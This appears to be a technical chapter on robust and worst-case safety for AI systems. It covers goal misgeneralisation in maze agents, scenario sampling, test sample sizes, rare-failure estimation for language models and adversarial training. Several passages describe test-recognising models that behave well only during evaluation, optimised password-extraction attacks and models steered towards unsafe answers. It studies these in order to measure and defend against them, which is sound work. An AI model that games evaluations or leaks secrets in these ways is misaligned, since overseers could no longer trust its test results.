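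The first theorem states that if α is at most ε, training for the average permits a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short on the true goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1, and only in a share α of training environments, so its average loss is at most α. With α and ε both 1%, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy could be within 0.01 of the best average in training and still lose more than 0.9 in deployment. Whether training finds such a policy depends on which solutions the network tends to learn.

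According to the second theorem, if a policy can observe which environment it is in and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of environments. This is because a single policy can then be optimal in every environment, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε in each environment. If the policy cannot observe the environment, the bound increases by the minimum worst-case regret.

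Other assumptions are harder to meet in practice. Training must be able to include environments where the two goals differ, and the reward there must reflect the true goal. The adversary also has to find the highest regret, though if it falls short, the bound worsens only in proportion. The comparison with averaging is a little unfair, because getting within ε of the best in every environment is much harder than doing so on average.

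### The cheese mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether real training methods come close to the theory. They used three kinds of maze and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In the first kind, the proxy was the top-left corner, and in the second it was a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training mazes, so the mouse could learn to collect them for their own sake, but the deployment mazes had ten keys and only three chests.

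Domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation in the corner and key mazes until α reached about 10%, while about 1% was enough to prevent it in the dish mazes. The regret-based methods repeatedly trained on a stored collection of mazes with high estimated regret. In the corner mazes, all of these methods generalised correctly at 1%, and some at lower values. The most advanced method, ACCEL, also made random edits to the mazes in its collection. When the researchers gave it the exact best attainable return for each maze, it was robust in all three kinds of maze even when α was 0.001%.

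Extra training did not close the gap in the dish mazes, where domain randomisation did worse at low α after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. More varied training data is another approach to goal misgeneralisation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) lists several others, including training that keeps a policy uncertain about which goal its designers intended.

The regret-based methods failed when the mazes that exposed the proxy were too rare for them to find. At α = 0, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could move the cheese away from the proxy. Some policies also had blind spots, meaning the mouse did not find the cheese at some positions in a maze but did at others.

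Regret was hard to estimate in the key mazes. When the exact best return was unavailable, the methods used the highest return from any earlier attempt at the maze. A mouse seldom does well by chance in a maze with few chests, so this estimate was too low, and the mazes that mattered most appeared to have little regret. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation.

Other estimates have similar weaknesses. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent and use its return as the estimate, but So and colleagues point out that if both agents fail in a hard environment, the estimated regret there is zero, the same as in an impossible one. Training a fresh policy in each environment can give a better estimate, but it takes far more computation and may still fail. The best return found so far is only a lower bound on the best attainable return, so a developer who relies on it will underestimate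 regret wherever success is possible but no policy has achieved it yet.

In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced regret with maximin by having the adversary collect the mazes with the lowest returns. In the corner version, about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The resulting policies failed even in ordinary mazes, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from. They also prove that maximin permits goal misgeneralisation, because a policy that does as well as possible in the worst mazes need only match that return in the others.

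Regret can fail in the same way when a policy cannot tell environments apart. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal hidden at one end of the crossbar. The correct end gives a reward of 1 and the wrong end −1. Guessing gives an average reward of 0, while knowing the goal's location would give 1, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 1. In ordinary mazes the reward is 0.9, and regret never exceeds 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and a policy that cannot solve any ordinary maze can still have the lowest possible worst-case regret.

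Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the policy's behaviour in the T-mazes and then minimising the worst regret among the remaining environments. If the policy can't reduce its regret in some of those, the method fixes its behaviour there too and continues with the rest. This preserves the original worst-case guarantee, and each round lowers the worst regret in the remaining environments or leaves it unchanged. The policy has to keep its fixed behaviour whenever its observations could have come from a T-maze, so the method helps only where the policy can tell the environments apart.

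### Relaxing the limit, dropping the environment or minimising regret

The company from the first section chose an autonomy level x, with a benefit of 10x and a harm limit of 1.2. Harm was x, 2x or 12x in the mild, moderate and severe environments. This section adds a hopeless environment where harm is 1.5 + 30x, so even a system with no autonomy breaks the limit. The table compares five responses.

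| Response | x | Benefit | Harm, severe | Harm, hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the hopeless environment | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Raise its limit to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Raise its limit to 2 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 0.31 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Use x = 0.1, but stop in the hopeless environment | 0.1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Dropping the environment restores a useful answer but raises the harm there from an unavoidable 1.5 to 4.5. A developer also has an incentive to call an environment hopeless, because dropping it permits a more useful system. Failing to find a safe policy is weak evidence that none exists.

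If the company instead raises the limit to the lowest attainable harm, it must set x to zero everywhere. A limit of 2 allows a little autonomy, but somebody has to decide that the extra 0.5 of harm is acceptable. It is better to relax the limit only in environments where it cannot be met. If harm in the hopeless environment were 1.5 at every x, raising the limit to 1.5 everywhere would let harm in the severe environment rise to 1.5, even though the company could keep it to 1.2.

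Minimising worst-case regret gives the most harmful answer. The score is benefit minus harm, with x between 0 and 1. In the mild environment, the best score is 9, at x = 1, so regret is 9(1 − x). In the hopeless environment, the best choice is x = 0 and regret is 20x. Worst-case regret is lowest where these two are equal, at x = 9/29, or about 0.31, and harm in the severe environment is then three times the limit. Without the hopeless environment, minimax regret would give x = 9/11, and severe harm would be eight times the limit. A policy can therefore have the lowest possible worst-case regret and still break a limit that other policies satisfy. To prevent this, the designer can first impose the harm limit wherever it is attainable, then minimise regret only among the policies that meet it.

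Another way to relax a limit is to replace it with a penalty. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that penalties can approximate a strict constraint as closely as desired. If the penalty grows with the amount of harm, it still distinguishes better policies from worse ones in an environment that cannot be made safe. But the penalty must be large enough. In a simple task from *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), where a controller has to keep an object within bounds, cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter of its usual value reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

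### Least harm and safe fallbacks

In Zhang and colleagues' method, if some policy can stay safe from the current state, the system maximises its reward subject to staying safe. Otherwise it minimises the peak harm, the worst violation at any moment. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) applies much the same rule to policies learned from recorded data.

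In FAITH, one network proposes an action and a second network, the filter, corrects it. The filter uses an estimate of the lowest peak harm the system can still achieve after each action. If the proposed action is safe by this estimate, the filter leaves it almost unchanged. If it is unsafe, the filter makes the smallest correction that restores safety. If no action is safe, the filter moves towards the one with the least predicted harm. The system does not need to switch to a separate emergency controller.

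The researchers tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep out of areas where people might be standing. In the first task, the robot walked at a commanded speed from a standing start, and it could always stay safe by standing still. FAITH kept the robot out of the protected areas in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and retained 97% of the reward.

In the second task, the robot was pushed at the start, so standing still was no longer safe. FAITH's safety rate was 85.45%, compared with 21.53% without a filter and 84.52% for the best conventional filter. In the runs where every method failed, the robot's deepest intrusion into a protected area with FAITH was on average about 40% smaller than without a filter, and 7% smaller than with the best conventional one. The robot did this partly by letting itself fall away from the protected area, which reduced its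 reward by about a third. Falling did not count as unsafe, and the harm measure did not include how hard the robot would hit somebody. Protecting the robot as well would require a different measure.

If the designer already has a fallback policy that satisfies the harm limit in every environment, the robust problem is feasible. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this by assuming that the designer starts with policies that meet the limit with room to spare. The safety constraint then stays feasible throughout learning, as long as the method's confidence bounds hold. Such a fallback can be hard to find. Shutdown may be safe for a warehouse robot in every environment on the list, but not for an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air.

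A language model can refuse a request, and its developer can decline to release it. Refusal prevents the harm an answer might do, but it can leave someone who has swallowed poison without urgent advice. If the harm limit covers harm from refusals as well as from answers, a model that refuses every request may still exceed it. A system can also hand the decision to a human mentor, which helps only if the mentor responds in time and knows what to do.

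Stopping in the hopeless environment gives the best results in the table above, but only because harm there is lowest at x = 0 and because the system recognises the environment before it acts. If it mistakes the hopeless environment for the mild one, it continues at x = 0.1 and causes 4.5 units of harm. A fallback also has to stay available until the system needs it. The car can stop on ice within 50 metres only if it is going no faster than about 14 metres per second, so the policy has to slow the car before determining whether the road is icy.

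## Testing on a sample of environments

Most of the methods described so far need either a formula for the uncertainty set or a list of its members. A designer who has neither may still be able to draw environments at random from a simulator or from records of past use. In the *scenario approach*, the designer draws N environments, called *scenarios*, and finds the best policy that satisfies the constraint in all of them. Engineers had used this as a rule of thumb for decades before the mid-2000s, when Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi worked out how well such a policy should do in environments outside the sample.

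Their measure is the *violation probability*, the probability that a newly drawn environment breaks the constraint for a given policy. The approach therefore delivers a chance constraint. Suppose the company from the first section cannot list its three environments but can sample them. If it draws 50, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one is severe, in which case it sets autonomy to 0.1. Otherwise it will almost certainly set autonomy to 0.6, with a violation probability of 10%. If there is also an extreme environment with a probability of one in a million, the company will almost certainly miss it. The violation probability at autonomy 0.1 is then only one in a million, however far harm in the extreme environment exceeds the limit.

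### How many environments to draw

Suppose that harm is convex in the policy, and that the policy consists of d adjustable numbers. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling*, give the standard sample size:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the highest violation probability the designer will accept, and β is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the solution's violation probability exceeds ε. With d = 10, β = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, the designer needs 4,764 samples. Lowering β to 10⁻¹² raises this only to 7,527, but lowering ε to 10⁻⁶ instead raises it to about 47.6 million.

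The designer does not need to know how many environments there are or how likely each one is, since neither appears in the formula. Harm can also depend on the environment in any way, because the scenario approach does not search for the worst environment.

The d in the formula comes from the number of samples that can influence the answer. With a single variable such as autonomy, the highest harm rate in the sample fixes the solution, and removing any other sample would change nothing. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d samples matter in this way. Now pick any d of the N samples and solve the problem for those alone. The other N − d samples had no influence on the result, so if its violation probability is above ε, it satisfies all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N − d). There are C(N, d) ways to pick d samples from N, and the actual solution comes from one of them.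 The probability that its violation probability exceeds ε is therefore at most

C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N − d).

With ten variables and ε = 0.01, this falls below 10⁻⁶ at about 8,900 samples. In 2008, Campi and Simone Garatti found the exact answer for the worst convex problems, about 3,260 samples here. The standard formula is a convenient approximation that overestimates the number of samples needed.

Each tenfold cut in ε still requires ten times as many samples. Choi and colleagues try to avoid this by tightening the constraint and solving the problem with fewer samples. For one variable, ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the standard formula gives 7,992 samples. If the uncertain quantities follow a normal distribution, tightening the limit by a factor of 1.2 reduces this to 969. In a control problem with ε = 10⁻⁵, the standard method found no solution within an hour, while the tightened version took about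 65 seconds. The tightened solutions performed somewhat worse on the objective, but their violation probabilities stayed below the target when checked on a billion new draws. The reduction in samples depends on an assumption about how quickly extreme values become rare, and 969 samples provide little evidence about values that occur once in 100,000 draws. The supporting theorem also holds only in the limit as ε approaches zero.

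### Testing a finished policy

Suppose instead that the developer has already trained a policy and tests it on N newly drawn environments. If its violation probability is above ε, it passes each test with probability below 1 − ε, and all N tests with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep this at or below β, the developer needs

N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)),

which is roughly ln(1/β)/ε. For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this gives 2,995 tests. The number d has disappeared because the test environments had no influence on the policy. A network with a billion parameters needs no more tests than a thermostat.

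Passing 2,995 tests without a failure is usually taken to support a violation probability below 0.001 at 95% confidence. This means that a policy with a higher violation probability would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this policy has a 95% chance of being safe, which would also depend on how common safe policies were to begin with. A developer who wants to allow one failure has to plan for about 4,740 tests from the start.

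Choosing among several policies takes more tests. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates, each with a violation probability just above 0.001, and gives each one its own 2,995 tests. Each candidate has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. To keep 95% confidence in any candidate that passes, the developer has to limit each unsafe candidate's chance of passing to 0.05/100, or 0.0005. The chance that any unsafe candidate passes is then at most the sum of these chances, 5%, even if all the candidates take the same tests. Each candidate then needs ln(2,000) / (−ln 0.999), or 7,598, tests. For a million candidates, the number is only 16,803 each, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

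This calculation assumes that the test environments don't influence the set of candidates. But developers often test a model, look at the failures, retrain it and test it again. If they reuse the same environments, the retrained model depends on those environments, which no longer count as fresh draws. In the extreme case, a model memorises the right behaviour for all 7,598 environments, passes every test and fails everywhere else.

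The damage from reusing test environments depends on what the developer learns from each round. If the developer learns only that a candidate failed, they could have chosen the next one in advance, so 100 attempts involve only 100 possible candidates. If they also see which environments caused the failure, the next candidate could be any of a vast number. It is then safer to draw new environments before testing it, while still allowing for the number of attempts. HC-RLHF, a method for training language models, also ends with a safety test on held-out data.

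The table gives sample sizes at 95% confidence. The last two rows use the convex formula.

| What the developer does | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one finished policy | 299 | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| Choose among 100 finished policies | 757 | 7,598 | 7.6 million |
| Optimise 10 variables on the sample | 2,600 | 25,992 | 26 million |
| Optimise a billion variables on the sample | 200 billion | 2 trillion | 2 quadrillion |

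### Certifying a policy on its own training sample

The last row is no use for training a large network. The formula also does not apply there, because harm is not convex in the network's parameters. Without convexity, more than d samples can influence the solution. Suppose a company has 1,000 settings ranked by usefulness, and each environment makes exactly one of them harmful. If the sampled environments rule out settings 1 to 40, the company picks setting 41, so its choice depends on 40 samples even though it had only one number to choose (d = 1).

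The counting argument still works if the designer counts the influential samples afterwards. This is the idea behind *wait-and-judge* theory, which *Scen-Opt* (2026), a paper about a scenario-optimisation toolbox, describes as a major turning point because it extended the approach far beyond convex problems. The *complexity* k of a solution is the size of the smallest group of samples that would have produced the same solution. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, give the resulting guarantee. With probability at least 1 − β, the violation probability is at most 1 − t, where t is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

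(β/N) Σ C(m, k) t^(m − k) = C(N, k) t^(N − k),

and the sum runs from m = k to N − 1. The bound is roughly k/N plus a margin that shrinks as N grows. If k = N, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, apply this to an aircraft controller. They sampled 2,000 versions of the aircraft, varying seven uncertain parameters, and designed one controller to keep all of them stable at the lowest guaranteed cost. Only four of the 2,000 samples determined the solution, so the violation probability is at most 1.53%, with β = 10⁻⁷. If they had designed on 1,000 samples and tested on the other 1,000, the lowest bound they could have certified at the same confidence is 1.6%, and only if the controller passed every test.

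*Post-design certification* extends the guarantee to properties that played no part in the design. The controller's guaranteed cost was 12.04, which Carè and colleagues considered rather high, so they asked how often the cost would exceed 80% of that figure. They tested a stricter condition that ensures the lower cost, and it failed in 71 of the 2,000 samples. They added these 71 to the four influential samples and used k = 75 in the same equation, which gives a bound of 6.94%. The observed rate of 3.55% would have been too optimistic as a guarantee, because the same samples had shaped the controller. The method lets a designer optimise a convenient substitute for the real goal and then certify the real goal without collecting more data.

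For neural networks, the obstacle is the complexity, which Gallo and colleagues note has no general limit in advance and may be as large as N. Calculating it may also require removing samples one by one and retraining the network each time. If every training example shifts the parameters slightly, no smaller group of examples reproduces exactly the same network, and the bound is 1. A developer with a large network is therefore usually better off testing the finished model on fresh environments.

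There is an exception when the environment adds some background harm but does not change how much harm the policy itself does. The sampled environment with the most background harm then determines which policies are allowed, and k is at most one for each constraint, however complicated the policy is. Gallo and colleagues use this to schedule power stations, where uncertain demand enters the constraints in the same way. The exception does not cover the company's harm rates, because they multiply the autonomy level. It also does not cover prompts that exploit a particular model's weaknesses.

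### What the sample leaves out

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution the samples came from. If no environment is more than r times as likely in deployment as in testing, the violation probability can rise by at most a factor of r. If r is 100, a policy certified to have a violation probability of at most 0.001 could fail 10% of the time. Passing random tests is also weak evidence of safety against an attacker who searches for failures.

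The samples also have to be independent. If a developer writes 30 prompts and generates 100 variations of each, the 3,000 tests may contain little more information than the original 30. A model that can recognise tests and behaves well only during them will pass however many are run, because every test differs from deployment in a way that changes the model's behaviour.

A developer needs about three million tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶. A system with that failure rate would still be expected to fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that the expected number is at most one, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

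Testing a sample of environments can support a worst-case guarantee if the developer knows something about the environments between the tested ones. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, distinguish statistical guarantees from those that rely on a limit to how fast a system's behaviour can change. Suppose that harm changes by at most 0.4 for each unit of change in the environment. If a test measures harm of 1.0 and the highest acceptable harm is 1.2, every environment within half a unit of the tested one is safe. But testing ten values of each of ten uncertain parameters, in every combination, takes ten billion tests, and nobody knows a useful limit on how fast behaviour can change for language models.

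### Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A test without failures only gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10% by plain sampling takes around ten million samples. Several recent methods need far fewer because they make failures more common during testing and then correct the estimate to account for this.

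The standard correction is *importance sampling*. The tester draws cases from an altered distribution in which failures are common, and weights each failure by its true probability divided by its altered probability. If a failing case has a true probability of 10⁻⁵ and an altered probability of 0.1, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

Kim and colleagues altered the distribution of inputs. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, and found that a few values caused most of the failures. In one problem, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. By learning which values to sample more often, they reduced the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. They did not test the method on combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures, where it would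 save the most runs.

The same correction works for outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes sampling from a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per query. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when each was asked 10,000 times.

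Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine reweighting with extrapolation. They start with a model before and after safety training and exaggerate the difference between the two in the unsafe direction. At each step, the adjusted model chooses the next token with log-probability

log p_before + α(log p_before − log p_after),

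minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α = −1 gives the safety-trained model, α = 0 gives the original, and higher values usually make failures more common.

In one test, a model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. For both the original and the safety-trained model, 2,000 attempts typically produced no failures. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed, or 12.1%. ALE extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale from there back to α = −1, the safety-trained model. It calculates the slope from the same 124 failures, by averaging how fast each one's log-probability changes with α. If the slope were 1.7, the estimated failure rate for the safety-trained model would be 0.121 × exp(−1.7 × 5.5), or about one in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of about 2.5.

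Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. The method used up to about 1,000 labelled outputs to estimate rates down to about 10⁻⁵, which can take hundreds of thousands of outputs to measure directly. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) used a similar extrapolation between Qwen 3 4B and a version that no longer refuses requests. It needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than plain sampling to identify which harmful prompts the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. This is easier than estimating the rate of compliance.

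These methods can miss failures that the unsafe version does not share. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave the example of a model that calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and "numbskull" once in a million. If the unsafe version only says "numbskull", extrapolation gives a rate of one in a million and misses the more common insult. Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem in practice with longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways. Reweighting sometimes gave estimates that were far off, but extrapolation avoided the largest errors.

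Events that are rarer still are harder to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in transformers of one to four layers. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero. A method that recombines the model's internal activations tended to overestimate the probability. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer the overestimates, since a false alarm is less serious than an estimate of zero for a failure that does happen.

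### Forecasting from test prompts to deployment

A model may fail at very different rates on similar prompts, so an accurate failure rate for one may not apply to the others. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand after one rewording of the request. A developer therefore also has to estimate the failure rate for the worst prompt the model will receive in deployment.

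Jones and colleagues address this problem with the forecasts described in the first section. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt, convert it to a score, and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. If the points lie close to a straight line, extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of many more prompts. Across all their tests of the worst misuse prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low.

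The method does less well on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

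They show how a rare kind of prompt can cause this. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contains no attacks, the line through the highest test scores describes only ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully can't reveal the attacks.

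Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. A variant of the training without a safeguard improved the forecast partly by making the model worse, and the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks updates that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk score.

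Training can also help when deployment prompts differ from test prompts, if the developer has examples of the deployment prompts. Without such examples, the error has no general limit. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

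## Searching for the worst environment during training

A random sample of environments seldom contains the ones an attacker would choose. *Adversarial training* looks for those directly. A search procedure finds inputs or environments where the current model does badly, the model trains on them, and the search starts again. If θ stands for the model's parameters and g(θ, u) is the harm in environment u minus the harm limit, the problem is to

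minimise over θ the maximum over u in U of g(θ, u).

A model that brings this maximum down to zero or below is robustly feasible.

Most early research on adversarial training used image classifiers, and the standard formula there is a little different. It takes examples x with correct labels y and lets an adversary add a small change, or *perturbation*, δ from a permitted set Δ to each one:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)].

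Here f(x) is the model's answer, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong it is. The formula takes the maximum only over changes to each example, then averages over examples. A model can therefore score well overall and still fail completely on a few examples. Inputs that aren't close to any example don't count.

Suppose a filter gives each message a danger score of 3x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two measured features, and blocks the message if the score is positive. A harmful message has both features at 0.5, so it scores 0.5 and the filter blocks it. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2. One round of adversarial training goes as follows:

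1. Search: the score falls when x₁ falls or x₂ rises, so the search moves the message to (0.3, 0.7).
2. Find a failure: the score is now 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, and the filter lets the message through.
3. Update: a simple training rule adds the missed message to the weights, which changes the score to 3.3x₁ − 1.3x₂. The altered message now scores 0.08, so the filter blocks it.
4. Repeat: the search attacks the new filter, starting from this message and others.

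After the update, the filter also blocks a harmless message at (0.2, 0.4), because its score has risen from −0.2 to 0.14.

For a neural network, the search usually takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, returning to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. With ten steps, each update needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Unlike the cutting-plane method, ordinary adversarial training does not re-solve the problem using all the failures found so far, so a later update can bring an old failure back.

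### When the search finds nothing

The search in the filter example finds the exact worst case because the score is linear in the features. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, point out that gradient search is not guaranteed to find the worst case for neural networks. They add that the search can be harder than training. A large network has more parameters than it needs, which helps training find a good solution, but the search can adjust only the input.

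Any failure the search finds is real, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. As with cutting planes, finding no violation proves nothing unless the developer can show that the search comes close enough to that maximum.

A weak search can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Robey and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits against perturbations from a one-step search. It classified 98.1% of digits correctly when they attacked it with a one-step search, but only 13.0% when the search took ten steps. Training had removed the failures that one step could find but left many others. The classifier's worst-case accuracy is at most 13.0%, and may be lower, since a better search might find more failures.

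### Replacing the worst perturbation with a distribution

*Semi-infinite constrained learning* avoids having to find a single worst perturbation. A semi-infinite optimisation problem has finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. Robey and colleagues put adversarial training into a similar form. They give each example its own bound t(x, y), require the loss to stay below that bound for every perturbation, and minimise the average bound.

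A Lagrangian method puts a price on each of these constraints. There is one constraint for each perturbation, so the prices for an example form a function over Δ. Raising the bound by one unit costs one unit of the objective and relaxes all the constraints at once, so at the optimum the prices add up to one. They can therefore serve as a probability distribution λ over perturbations, and the problem becomes

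minimise over θ the maximum over λ of the average loss when δ comes from λ.

The average loss is linear in λ, so this maximisation has no misleading local maxima. The difficulty is that a distribution over thousands of dimensions is a much larger object than a single perturbation. Robey and colleagues derive a formula for it, under mild conditions:

λ(δ) = max(0, ℓ(f(x + δ), y) − μ)/γ,

where μ is a cut-off and γ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only four perturbations, with losses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With μ = 0, their probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the average loss is 2.33. With μ = 1, only the last two have positive probability and the average is 2.67. Once μ reaches 2, all the probability is on the worst perturbation and the average is 3.

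Nobody knows the right cut-off in advance, so the algorithm, DALE, uses μ = 0. It draws perturbations by taking gradient steps with random noise, which can move the search away from a local maximum. With these approximations, the exact equivalence with the worst case no longer holds. In the example, the average of 2.33 understates the worst loss, and the sampler may miss a dangerous region. A model trained this way still needs a separate check of its worst case.

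DALE also limits the loss on unaltered examples, and it adjusts the penalty for breaking that limit during training. This reverses the basic robust problem, where the constraint is on worst-case harm. Robey and colleagues tested DALE on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed each colour value to change by about 3% of its range. A classifier with ordinary training was 94.0% accurate on unaltered images and 0.01% accurate under a 20-step search. Standard adversarial training gave 83.8% and 48.1%. DALE did slightly better on both, with 85.0% and 50.1%, but it still misclassified about half the images under the search.

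### Ignoring a small fraction of perturbations

Much of the loss in ordinary accuracy may come from guarding against very rare perturbations. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, therefore ignore a small fraction ρ of the perturbations to each example. They replace the highest loss with the smallest number that the loss exceeds for at most a fraction ρ of random perturbations. This *probabilistic robustness* amounts to a chance constraint on the perturbations of each example.

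Suppose the loss is 0.1 for 99.5% of perturbations and 10 for the other 0.5%. The highest loss is 10, but the relaxed loss with ρ = 1% is only 0.1 because it ignores the worst 1% of perturbations. The relaxed loss is hard to optimise, so the training algorithm instead minimises the average loss over that worst 1%, which is 5.05. This average includes the ignored cases, but the algorithm estimates it from random draws, which seldom include a very rare failure.

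The relaxation can reduce the amount of data needed. For any small number ρ₀, Robey and colleagues construct a class of models in which exact worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀). If the learner may ignore a fraction ρ₀ or more, a fixed number is enough, as in ordinary learning. Such a gap can arise when models differ only in the tiny regions where they fail. A learner that must avoid every such region needs data to tell the models apart, while one that may ignore tiny regions can choose any of the models. The gap has no upper limit but grows slowly, since log₂(1/ρ₀) is only about 20 when ρ₀ is one in a million.

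Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved in 2019 that for some classes of models that are learnable in the ordinary sense, no amount of data lets a learner reliably pick a member with nearly the best worst-case performance. They also proved that a learner can succeed if it is allowed to combine several models into a predictor outside the class.

Classifiers lose little accuracy under the relaxation because random perturbations are much less harmful than ones an attacker chooses. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. A random perturbation points almost entirely in directions that don't affect the score. For 99% of random perturbations, the harmful shift in the score is less than about 4% of what an attacker could cause with a perturbation of the same size. A classifier allowed to fail on one random perturbation in a million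 still has to withstand only 9% of the attacker's shift. Robey and colleagues prove, for a simple classification problem, that the accuracy lost to probabilistic robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. This holds for any positive ρ, but not for ρ = 0.

Their CIFAR-10 results show what an attacker can do with the ignored perturbations.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under adversarial search |
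|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Standard adversarial training | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| DALE | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The probabilistically robust classifier does best against random perturbations and worst against an attacker. Lowering ρ improves its resistance to attack but reduces its ordinary accuracy. The method suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise, but a developer who expects attacks still has to search for the worst case.

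### Situations nobody can construct in training

Image attacks usually have to stay close to a real photograph, but the situations that could lead an advanced AI system to cause a catastrophe may resemble nothing in its training data. In 2018, Paul Christiano suggested three ways to improve worst-case performance in such systems: adversarial training, formal verification, and inspection of a model's internals. He was more concerned about malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something harmful, than about honest mistakes. He assumed that a capable overseer could recognise a catastrophic action when shown one, so the remaining problem was to find the situations that lead to such actions.

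Christiano worried that the search would miss failures that would later appear in deployment. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A search lasting a year finds 24 failures, and one lasting a thousand years finds only 34. The outside world is far more complex than any training procedure and may produce the 35th failure.

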